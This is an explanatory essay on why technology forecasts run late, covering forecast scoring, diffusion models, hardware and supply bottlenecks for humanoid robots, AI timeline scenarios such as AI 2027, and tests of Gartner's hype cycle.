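# Which technology forecasts outrun reality: hype, slow adoption and the case for cautious hardware timelines

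## What it means for a forecast to outrun reality

A technology forecast predicts what a new machine or method will do, how many people will use it, and when. It outruns reality when the predicted event happens later than forecast or never happens. Engineers, investors, officials and journalists all have a reputation for making this error. The opposite error, in which the event happens earlier than predicted, gets less attention.

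As of December 2026, both errors are easy to find. AI systems prove famous theorems, which few people expected so early, while AI devices and robots are late or remain rare. OpenAI planned to ship its first device before the end of 2026 but has since told a court that customers will not have it before the end of February 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). Tesla has postponed its humanoid robot Optimus four times since 2022, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026). The American company 1X sells a household robot, NEO, but it can do only basic chores on its own. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely for other tasks, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

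### Five events behind one forecast

A forecaster who writes that household robots will arrive by 2030 may mean any of five events. The first is a demonstration, in which the maker shows a capability (what a system can do under test conditions) in conditions the maker chose. The second is a product on sale. The third is reliable routine operation, when the machine does its job day after day. Once people outside the company use it routinely, the technology has reached deployment. The fourth is mass adoption, which is much harder to reach because it requires regular use by at least half of the people, households or firms that could use the technology. The fifth is an effect on the economy large enough to measure in output or employment.

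A company can have a product on sale and ship thousands of units before many customers depend on it for ordinary work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. It also cites a count by the research firm Counterpoint, which found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or buyers who wanted them for gathering data.

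In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make mistakes by jumping between four processes that run at different speeds: research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of an economy. He estimates that the last takes more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use, citing examples such as domestic electrification and container shipping. That estimate is based on his reading of history rather than a measurement, but the distinction between the four processes does not depend on it.

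The same forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on whether it is read as predicting a demonstration or mass adoption. Suppose someone in 2010 had predicted self-driving cars on American roads by 2015. If a demonstration was enough, the forecast would have come true three years early, when Brooks rode in a Google prototype onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office in 2012. But it would still be wrong today if it meant mass adoption. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars in that city, let alone the country.

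One remedy is to date each event separately. In January 2018 Brooks did this for a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that no laboratory had yet shown the capability and that the "homes" in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways.

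### Scoring a dated forecast

Scoring a forecast requires four things: the date it was made, the date it named, an event that outsiders can recognise, and the date that event occurred. Brooks's list is a useful example because he has scored it publicly every January since 2018 without changing the original wording. He marks each forecast as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Most entries say "no earlier than" a given year, some add a "by" year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that he did well but was slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist.

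A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes early, so it still counts as not wrong if the event comes thirty years late or never. Brooks now thinks his dates of this kind for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, are wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as not wrong. A "by" forecast is wrong if the event comes late. Brooks forecast that space companies would fly tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the first date but wrong about the second, because the only two companies in the business both paused their flights. Most of the forecasts in his table are "no earlier than" dates, so his good record is strong evidence that he was not too pessimistic but much weaker evidence that he was not too optimistic.

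Someone must also decide whether the event has happened. In 2018, Brooks used "driverless" to mean a car that needed no human help. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but receive some help from remote humans, and Brooks chose to relax his definition and count them in his forecast about driverless taxis in fifty large cities. The meaning of "flying car" has changed even more. The term once meant a vehicle that could both drive and fly, but companies now apply it to electric aircraft without wheels. Brooks judges his own forecasts, and someone else could decide either case differently.

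Once the dates are settled, the delay ratio gives the size of the error. It is the time an event took, counted from the date of the forecast, divided by the time forecast:

delay ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of the forecast)

If a 2016 forecast says a product will be on sale in 2021, and it goes on sale in 2031, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 15 years ÷ 5 years = 3. A ratio of 1 means the event came on time. If the product had gone on sale in 2019, the ratio would have been 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

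Dividing the actual time by the forecast time makes forecasts of different lengths easier to compare than counting the years of lateness does. A ten-year delay is a severe error on a five-year forecast but a modest one on a fifty-year forecast, where the ratio is 1.2. However, very short forecasts can produce extreme ratios. A gadget promised for next month that ships in four months has a ratio of 4, though it is only three months late. Ordinary averages can also mislead. If one event takes three times as long as forecast and another takes a third as long, the errors are equal in proportion and opposite in direction, but the mean of 3 and 1/3 is about 1.67, which looks like a general tendency to lateness. The median of a large set, or the geometric mean (for two values, the square root of their product), avoids this distortion.

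### Open, vague and forgotten forecasts

Many forecasts have no final ratio because the event has not happened. If the product promised in 2016 for 2021 is still missing in 2026, ten years have passed instead of five, so the ratio is at least 2 and rises every year. Statisticians call such cases censored. Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 forecasts were still open in mid-2026. Leaving out censored cases makes forecasters look better than they are. If one 2016 forecast for 2021 was fulfilled in 2022 and another is still open, counting only the fulfilled one gives a ratio of 1.2 and misses the larger error. Treating the open case as though the event had happened today also understates the delay, and some events will never happen. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Their methods take into account that these patients survived at least that long,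 and the same methods suit open forecasts.

Vague forecasts are worse than open ones because waiting will never settle them. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the science writer Matt Ridley recalls Bill Clinton's remark, when the first draft of the human genome was announced in 2000, that it was now conceivable that our grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. Because Clinton said only that this was conceivable, he would not be wrong if it never happened. Industrial terms can be just as vague. In September 2026, representatives of the Chinese carmaker XPENG told Live Science that their humanoid robot IRON had entered mass production. On 25 November the company announced that mass production would begin in 2027, according to Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026). Unless "mass production" is defined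 as a number of units per month, nobody can say which date to enter in the formula.

A forecast can also have a date and still be too vague to be informative. Brooks predicted that a generally acknowledged "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models became that in 2023. He scores the prediction as correct but says he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

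Lists of famous failed forecasts, such as underwater cities and helicopter commutes, prove little about how often forecasts fail, because their compilers chose the entries for having failed. A compiler could find ten good anecdotes in a hundred forecasts whether thirty of them failed or ninety. To estimate how often forecasters are too optimistic, a researcher has to collect forecasts before their outcomes are known, or at least select them by a rule that ignores the outcome, and has to include the successes and the forecasts that were too pessimistic.

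Many forecasts have been too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that over-optimism is the general pattern, but lists mobile phones, computers, cars and railways among the technologies that spread further than people, sometimes including their inventors, expected. Ridley cites the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Yet people also overestimated one effect of railways. Supporters and opponents alike predicted that railways would do away with the horse, but freight still had to reach the station, so more rail traffic meant more work for horses, and their number in Britain peaked only in 1905.

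Some underestimates are missing from a forecaster's record because nobody wrote a forecast down. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth of about 38% a year. Brooks calls the scale very surprising and says he did not foresee it, but he had made no specific forecast about Falcon 9, so it does not count as a miss on his scorecard. Omissions can also hide errors in the other direction. Brooks nearly published a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200, but sensibly dropped it because he knew too little about the market. A published list of forecasts is therefore a selection from what its author believed.

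### Amara's law

According to Amara's law, the best-known claim about the direction of these errors, people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but also quotes a 1965 book by the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who contrasted one year with five or ten and already called the idea a modern maxim. The quotation collection WIST (2023) dates Bill Gates's version, which contrasts two years with ten, to 1996.

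Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that he expects the first instance is in some report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s. Amara regarded the idea as an observation and a rule of thumb, and was uncomfortable when others named it after him.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers a reasonable explanation for why both halves of the law might hold, which is that people look at the technology and neglect the economy around it. Digital music is one of its examples. MP3 compression made it practical to move songs across networks, and Napster showed that listeners wanted them, but there were no licences or workable ways to pay. Early forecasters overlooked these obstacles, and the commercial promise at first came to little. An observer of the lawsuits and falling revenues could fairly have concluded that enthusiasts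 had exaggerated, but would have overlooked what could build up once firms cleared the obstacles. Over the next two decades companies assembled the missing parts, and streaming changed how people make, sell and find music.

As usually stated, the law is very hard to test because it doesn't specify how long the short and long runs are or how to measure a technology's effect. A technology that disappoints after five years fits the first half of the law. If it is a great success after thirty, it fits the second half, and if it is still disappointing, a defender can reply that the long run has not begun. The wording also permits two readings, either of which could be true without the other. The law may be about how far ahead a forecast looks, so that people today expect too much of the next two years and too little of the next twenty. Or it may be about the technology's age, so that people expect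 too much when it is new and too little after the first disappointments.

Ridley guesses that people expect too much of a new technology's first ten years, too little of its first twenty, and about the right amount of its first fifteen. But he chooses when to start counting. He counts the internet's fifteen years from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which takes him to the dotcom crash. Counting from the excitement about the Web in 1995 would take him to 2010 and give a quite different picture.

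The delay ratio allows a stricter version of Amara's claim, at least for timing. If he was right about how errors vary with a forecast's range, short-range forecasts should have ratios above 1 and long-range ones below 1. But a forecast made in 2006 for 2036 can have a final ratio today only if the event came early, so an audit that drops open cases will make long-range forecasters look too cautious whether or not they were.

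### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of how technologies spread can explain why use lags behind invention, but they rarely give a date for a particular product. The hype cycle, a curve published by the consultancy Gartner, shows expectations rising to a peak, collapsing and partly recovering. Tests of it can show whether public attention follows that path, but not whether people use the technology. Audits of old forecasts come closest to measuring delay directly, but they require forecasts that were precisely worded and preserved. Forecasting tournaments avoid hindsight by having many people answer the same dated questions in advance, but most of the questions close too soon to test foresight over decades. Case histories of cars, robots and consumer devices can show why a particular product was late, but not how common such delays are, because researchers pick well-known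 cases. Measurements of AI use show how many people and firms have adopted a tool so far, but not how much they gain from it or how many will follow. Tests on historical data can rank forecasting methods, but the ranking holds for future technologies only if they behave like those in the data.

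## Why adoption trails capability, and hardware trails software

A technology can work well and still have few users for years. People need to hear of it, decide it is worth the trouble and change how they work. Social scientists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through a population, and they have studied it in everything from farm seed to computers. Physical products take longer still, because somebody has to build, certify and repair every unit.

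### How use spreads

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard account in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He drew heavily on a study by Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross (1943) of 259 farmers in two Iowa communities, all but two of whom took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941. The new seed yielded more and withstood drought better, but many farmers knew about it for years before planting any, and they usually tried it on a small plot first. Most of them heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did more to convince them to plant it.

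Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their habits, is easy to understand and cheap to try, and gives results that others can see. A free chatbot meets nearly all of these conditions. A household robot is expensive to try, and its owner may have to clear the floor for it.

A chart of total adopters over time usually shows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then slow again. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass reduced the process to one equation:

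adoption rate among those who have not yet adopted = p + qF

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The constant p represents the influence of advertising, news and people's own judgement, which doesn't depend on F. The constant q represents the influence of earlier adopters, which grows as F grows. At launch F is zero, so people adopt only because of the influences in p. Later qF becomes larger than p and adoption speeds up, until so few potential adopters remain that it slows again.

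Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann (1990) reviewed 213 applications of such models and found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. A product with those values reaches about 4% of its eventual market after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten, and grows fastest a little after year six. But the eventual market may be small, so a product can reach most of it and still be far from mass adoption. If only 5% of households will ever want a product, 81% of its market is about 4% of households.

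The model describes finished curves well but is much less useful for forecasting, because early sales contain very little information about the size of the market. If M is the eventual number of adopters and N the number so far, the equation becomes:

new adopters per year = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

In the early years N is small, so the last term is close to zero. We can then estimate pM and q − p from sales, but learn almost nothing about M itself. Suppose one product has the average values of p and q and an eventual market of 100 million people, while another has p = 0.015, q = 0.365 and a market of 200 million. For both, pM is 3 million and q − p is 0.35.

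| Years since launch | Adopters if the market is 100 million | Adopters if the market is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 4 million |
| 2 | 9 million | 9 million |
| 3 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 5 | 33 million | 37 million |
| 10 | 81 million | 127 million |

An analyst with three years of slightly noisy sales figures could not tell these products apart, though one will end up with twice as many users as the other. Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass himself conceded in *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* (1990) that by the time the data allow a reliable estimate, it is too late to use the estimate for forecasting. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997) found that fits to short series also tend to underestimate the eventual market, putting it too close to the number of people who have already adopted.

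Forecasters can avoid the problem by borrowing p and q from similar products, but the forecast then depends on which products they consider similar. The published curves also come mostly from products that succeeded. Rogers called this the pro-innovation bias of his field.

The Bass model measures adoption from a product's launch, which may come long after invention. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and it marks when a country first used the technology, so mass adoption came later.

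Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrived faster than old ones. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use it. A technology's quick arrival is therefore weak evidence that heavy use will soon follow.

### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

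Adopters may also gain little until they reorganise. The classic case is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories around 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into lighter single-storey buildings that didn't have to support heavy shafting.

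That meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still ran. Growing industries, which were building anyway, changed first. The motor itself caused little of the delay, since it had worked for decades before productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s. David estimates that the growth of motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of that acceleration.

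Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a general theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), in which measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. A firm that adopts a major technology also has to redesign jobs, train staff and rewrite procedures. This work is a valuable investment, but national accounts mostly leave it out. If a company of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the service, its measured output per worker falls by about a tenth. Later the new procedures raise output, and productivity appears to jump because statisticians never counted the investment.

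The three economists estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if such hidden investment around computers and software had been counted. The theory explains why a useful technology can look useless for years. Since a useless technology would look the same at first, a forecaster cannot tell from flat productivity figures whether a rise is coming.

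### What physical products add

These delays affect both software and machines, but a machine also has to work reliably in the physical world. Most physical jobs have many steps. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time.

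These numbers help explain why demonstrations mislead. A company filming the first robot has about a nine-in-ten chance of getting a perfect run within five takes. A customer who gave the same robot twenty such jobs a day would see twelve or thirteen of them fail. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the robot cannot recover from them. If it notices and corrects nine slips out of ten, its 99% reliability becomes in effect 99.9%. Better AI could therefore make a robot far more reliable without any change to its motors. Programs also fail, but someone can usually rerun them at almost no expense, whereas a robot that breaks a glass cannot undo the damage by trying again.

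Proving that a machine is safe takes time, even when it is. Showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once per million operating hours requires about three million hours without an accident, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need about a year to accumulate those hours. If engineers change the design halfway through, a regulator may reasonably ask them to start again.

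Then the maker has to find the parts, and output cannot exceed what the scarcest part allows. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière estimated this limit for humanoid robots, of which the world made about 16,000 in 2025. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots could use. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million of those a year. Even if robots took all of them, the limit would be 500,000 humanoids a year.

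That limit is about thirty times current output and will rise as suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. But more dexterous robots could lower the limit, since some designs use dozens of actuators in each hand. New assembly plants take six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Slow production also keeps prices high, because unit costs tend to fall as cumulative output grows, a pattern called Wright's law.

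Adoption of durable goods such as cars is also slow because owners keep machines that still work. If a machine lasts 12 years and sales are steady, buyers replace about a twelfth of the stock each year. Even if every machine sold from the first day is the new type, it takes six years to make up half the stock. In practice, the new type's share of sales grows gradually. If that share rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, the new type takes eleven years to make up half the stock. Owners may scrap old machines early if the new type is much better or cheaper, which would shorten the delay. The delay doesn't apply to home robots, because they replace no earlier machine.

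Hardware is also harder to repair than software. A company can send a software fix to every copy overnight, but replacing a worn gear takes a spare part and a technician. If a million robots each needed a visit every month, and a technician could make four visits a day, the maker would need about 13,000 technicians. Halving the breakdowns would halve that number, so reliability affects the cost of ownership as well as the quality of the work. Somebody also has to pay when a machine hurts a person or floods a kitchen. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which don't exist for a new kind of machine.

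### Two versions of the slow view

In August 2026 Brooks estimated how long each of his four processes takes. He says research takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to get from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. Once a method works, people rush to improve it, with improvements arriving every six months or so, and excitement can spread even faster. But he says software usually takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to use at scale, and hardware takes longer.

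His software example is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux in 2012. For hardware, he starts with a talk he attended in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich.

An example from Brooks's own research, described in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, shows why adoption can take so long. In 1985, he and two researchers in Toulouse independently presented the same idea. A robot gradually loses track of its position as it maps a building, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct its estimates for the whole route. Hundreds of people worked on the method over the following twenty years, but using it with cameras became practical at large scale only after demand from deep learning had driven down the price of graphics chips. The missing component came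 from another industry, so more work on mapping alone would not have produced it on schedule.

Brooks's argument is weakest where he generalizes from these histories to a rule. Each interval depends on which events he chooses as its start and end. Counting Linux from 1991 to its adoption by Microsoft gives 21 years, but Linux ran a large share of web servers well before 2012. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", and offered no measurements. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrive sooner, which is evidence against him on that point. Their finding doesn't overturn his view of hardware, but it does make his estimate of fifty years for reshaping an economy a poor one to apply to every technology.

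The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so they still expect it to change a great deal. They divide its path into four stages, each with its own limit on speed: a method, a product built on it, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. A model can pass a bar exam without being a reliable product for lawyers, and adoption of a reliable product still depends on firms and courts changing their procedures. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also argues that AI systems increasingly have to learn from use, so slow adoption holds back the technology itself. He expects transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

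Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later clarified that they expect AI's effects to come slowly without predicting a slowdown in capabilities. They argue that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so effects would lag even if capabilities advanced quickly. American air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They also argue that earlier waves of technology have already sped up much of what computers can speed up, leaving bottlenecks that better computing does not relieve.

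One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples weakens their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. They present this as evidence that people are slow to adopt capabilities already available to them. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the right model automatically, so users no longer had to learn anything. Their argument requires most obstacles to adoption to be more like air traffic control than like a menu of models, and they have not measured what proportion are.

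Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes their reference class, the past cases they forecast from. She writes that electricity and the personal computer took decades, but social media, search engines and smartphones took off within years. She grants that the two may be right about slow institutions, but says that this slowness is a fact about institutions and does not make AI an ordinary technology. Institutions still matter for forecasting dates, whatever kind of technology AI turns out to be.

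### Could AI remove the delays?

Software now reaches users almost immediately because they already own the phone or computer it needs. ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after launch. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these were curious early users and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They accept that instant release removes one step, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. How much people use AI at work is a separate question, but they clearly no longer have to wait years for computers to become affordable, as earlier households did.

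Robots have no installed base comparable to the billion phones people already carry, though better software could improve some existing machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. An update can make such a machine more useful if its sensors and processor are good enough, but it cannot add hardware the machine lacks, such as hands.

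A more ambitious argument is that AI could design, test and run the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow the improvement of AI, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of everything else, such as the time it takes to build a factory or get a permit. Someone who takes both kinds seriously expects change to take decades.

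*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes the first bottleneck. In it, AI systems do research that improves their successors. A superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, and an AI far better than any human at every cognitive task arrives that December. By mid-2028 the public is using such a system, and it is transforming the economy.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By August, its estimate was roughly 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If that pace held, the delay ratio would be about 1.1 to 1.4, a small error for such an extreme forecast.

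The authors' own expectations moved later during 2025, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows, and then earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the AI Futures Project said in the title of its latest update that the intelligence explosion looked set for 2027 "after all".

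This is a good record on AI progress, but it is little evidence about factories. Most of the measures concern AI itself, such as how much it speeds up programming, and the date for the scenario's industrial boom has not arrived. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. An earlier forecast by Kokotajlo suggests that accuracy about technology need not carry over to society. In 2021 he wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". They also say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this.

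### How fast factories could multiply

*The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the second bottleneck and describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories can copy themselves about once a year. The third relies on very small machines that build things to order, a technology that does not yet exist.

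In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) derives a similar growth rate from the 2017 US input-output tables, government statistics that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a company that doubled its machines would lack the workers to run them, so the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. If machines could do all the work, the economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder uses John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's fastest possible growth and calculates that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would still double every 20 months.

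The financial incentive to use robots would be very large. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. Real robots would probably do worse at first, but even one that worked eight hours a day at half human speed would pay for itself in about 36 weeks, not counting the cost of repairs and supervision.

Binder's calculation depends most on its starting point, an AI that can do every remote job and can therefore operate any machine. He says current systems are not close to this. He also argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Those arms show that a machine under skilled control can do difficult work, but not that it can do so cheaply for years without breaking. A nuclear laboratory will pay for maintenance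 that a household or warehouse would not.

He is also too quick to dismiss diffusion. He calls a few extra years of it "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when forecasting full automation of the world, but those years are exactly what we need to estimate if we want to know how long robots will trail the AI that could run them.

His own model of the transition shows slower growth than the headline figure. The economy would start with hardly any robots and too few machine tools to build more, so total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

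Humanoid production starts from a small base, so even rapid growth would take years to make it large. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings, or more than 12 years at one doubling a year. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimates that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, and means this as a reason for caution. Robot production could therefore double every year, which would be astonishing growth for a whole economy, and still fit this slow forecast. To beat the forecast, producers would first have to take over factories, parts and workers from the rest of the economy.

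Countries have done something like this in wartime. Denain and Rivière compared annual growth before and after the shock in a number of cases. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in tank production from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with huge government funding. New plants also took time to reach full speed. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 but did not reach a rate of one aircraft an hour until 1944.

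Peacetime conversions can be quick too. Ford converted a Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But wartime governments could order companies to switch and guarantee to buy the output, and engineers already knew how to build most of the products. The cases also come from a list of production surges, which leaves out failed attempts.

Denain and Rivière use the wartime cases and their work on parts and factories to estimate how many humanoids the world could make if demand for robots surged suddenly at the end of 2027. They conclude that three years later it could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that human engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Binder's tens of millions would therefore require AI to achieve several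 times what capable people could with the same factories and parts. That is possible, but nobody has yet observed it in any industry.

AI could shorten some of the work. It can compare thousands of gearbox designs in simulation and plan a production line before the building is finished. Other steps are harder to speed up. A test that runs a gearbox for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months. Engineers can test many units at once under heavier loads, but they may then miss a fault that appears only with ordinary wear.

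The time AI saves depends on how much of the schedule it cannot speed up. Suppose a robot would normally take ten years to get from prototype to large-scale production, and AI does nine of those years of work ten times faster. If the remaining year is spent on approval and cannot be shortened, the total falls to 1.9 years. If four of the ten years cannot be shortened, it falls only to 4.6. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold, because workers freed from the other nineteen could do it. That holds when the limit is labour, but extra workers do not make a one-year safety trial finish sooner. Even in *AI 2027*, where a superintelligence produces new medicines every week, getting them through the American drug regulator is "excruciatingly slow".

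## The hype cycle tested against the record

Adoption curves like those of Rogers and Bass only go up. The hype cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995, instead charts expectations, which rise, fall and then partly recover. Gartner has published more than a hundred versions, covering nearly 2,000 technologies. Executives and investors use it to decide when to buy, and supporters of a disappointing technology often cite it as a reason to expect a comeback.

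### What the curve shows

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) ties the curve's five phases to events in the market. A "technology trigger", such as a public demonstration, attracts attention when only prototypes exist. At the "peak of inflated expectations", many small companies sell the technology, but the products are poor and hardly anyone uses them. Early trials then fail in public, reporters lose interest, and the technology enters the "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", the products improve and buyers learn what they are good for. The "plateau of productivity" begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it.

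Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to complete the cycle in five to eight years, a fast one in two to four, and a slow one in a decade or two. Gartner's Mark Raskino later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in the Irish Times article *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*.

The vertical axis is harder to define. Gartner labelled it "visibility" in 2003 but now says it measures expectations. These can move in opposite directions, since a fatal accident makes a technology more visible but lowers people's hopes for it. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts place a young technology mainly by how much hype surrounds it, and an older one mainly by its maturity and adoption. The left half of the curve therefore roughly tracks attention and the right half usefulness, so nobody could draw the whole curve by measuring one thing over time.

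In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, computing consultant Howard Fosdick (1992) drew separate curves for the publicity a technology received, such as articles and conferences, and its usefulness to corporate computing departments. One of his examples was IBM's database DB2, which got most of its publicity between its announcement in 1983 and 1985. It became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990. Fosdick admitted that he could not verify the curves quantitatively.

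Jackie Fenn published the hype cycle as a single curve in 1995, her first year at Gartner. Fosdick complains that Gartner often used his idea without credit, although Linden and Fenn acknowledge that he and others had noticed that hype comes before maturity.

Fosdick drew his curves for a technology that succeeds, so he assumed from the start that it would eventually become useful. Gartner's analysts place new technologies on the curve before anyone knows which will succeed, yet the curve shows all of them reaching the plateau.

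### What the tests found

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, and suggested that researchers look for such patterns within older models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle. Gartner's data ought to favour the curve, because an analyst who thinks a technology is rising steadily still has to place it on a line with a peak and a trough.

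The investor Michael Mullany went through the annual hype cycle charts for emerging technologies by hand because he had looked for a retrospective and found nothing useful. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he counted more than 200 technologies on the charts since 2000, of which more than 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful started early on the curve and moved along it roughly as drawn.

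He also found that Gartner had missed some important technologies or listed them late, including open-source software and virtualization software, which lets one server do the work of several. The smartphone appeared in 2006 already on the slope, apparently without having passed through a peak. It is hard to calculate a rate for these omissions without an agreed list of the technologies that mattered.

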